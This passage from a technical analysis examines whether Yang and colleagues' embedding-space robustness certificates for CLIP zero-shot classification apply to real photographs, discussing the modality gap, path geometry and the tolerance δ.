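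The comparison also uses only the share of each path on which the label holds, so it ignores where on the path the label fails. If the label holds on only the first 70% of one path, and fails only between 10% and 40% of another, both paths have a share of 70%.

### Whether each point on the path is an image

The certificate covers the embeddings on a path, so it applies to a photograph if the photograph's embedding lies on that path. The path starts at the embedding of a real picture, but the points further along may not be the embeddings of any image.

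*Mind the Gap* (2022) shows for several models, including CLIP, that image embeddings and text embeddings occupy completely separate regions, each a narrow cone. A prompt's embedding is therefore unlikely to be the embedding of any picture. However, the path never reaches the prompt's embedding, because it keeps the remainder z⊥ fixed.

The picture's embedding may hardly move along the path. Suppose the picture has a similarity of 0.30 to the first prompt and 0.28 to the second, and the prompts have a similarity of 0.9 to each other. The part of the embedding in the plane of the two prompts then has a length of about 0.30, and the path turns it by about 21 degrees. The path ends only 0.11 from its start, at a similarity of 0.994 to the original picture. In the gyoza example, the nearest photographs had similarities of at most 0.92 to the end of the path, which is a distance of 0.4 or more.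 The whole path would be less than a third as long as that. It would probably stay in the region of image embeddings, but so small a step may not make a gyoza triangular.

Yang and colleagues allow for a mismatch by certifying every embedding within a distance δ of the path. The label y is safe at a point if its score exceeds that of every other label c by more than δ·‖u_y − u_c‖, where u_y and u_c are the embeddings of the two captions. This is the transfer inequality in embedding space, and the Lipschitz constant is exact because the scores are linear. They checked the bound by sampling embeddings near the path, and the label nearly always held where the bound predicted it would. Those samples are vectors rather than images, so they test only the arithmetic. They did not measure δ, which they say would take extra annotation and calibration.

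The assumption defines δ as the largest distance between the embeddings of a matching image and text. Read literally, it leaves nothing to certify. Every vector on the path has length 1, so a label's lead can never exceed ‖u_y − u_c‖, and the condition fails everywhere once δ reaches 1. To keep δ below 1, every matching pair needs a similarity above 0.5, but CLIP's similarities for matching pairs are usually nearer 0.3, a distance of about 1.18.

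A more useful δ is the distance from the path to pictures that really show the change. If "gyoza" scores 0.30 and "samosa" 0.25, and the two captions have a similarity of 0.8, the tolerated δ is 0.05/0.63, or about 0.08. A photograph must then have a similarity of at least 0.997 to some point on the path for the guarantee to cover it, and the nearest photographs in the gyoza example had a similarity of 0.92. Yang and colleagues could use the image sequences to measure how far each picture's embedding lies from the path, but they compare the path only with the fitted arcs.

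They leave correcting the gap between images and text to future work. *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026) describes an extra training term that reduces the gap and improves classification, whereas *Mind the Gap* reports that a wider gap sometimes improves it. A smaller gap would reduce the value of δ, but a path between two prompts might still not pass through pictures of triangular gyoza. Yang and colleagues advise against reading their certificates as guarantees for arbitrary real-world changes or safety-critical uses.
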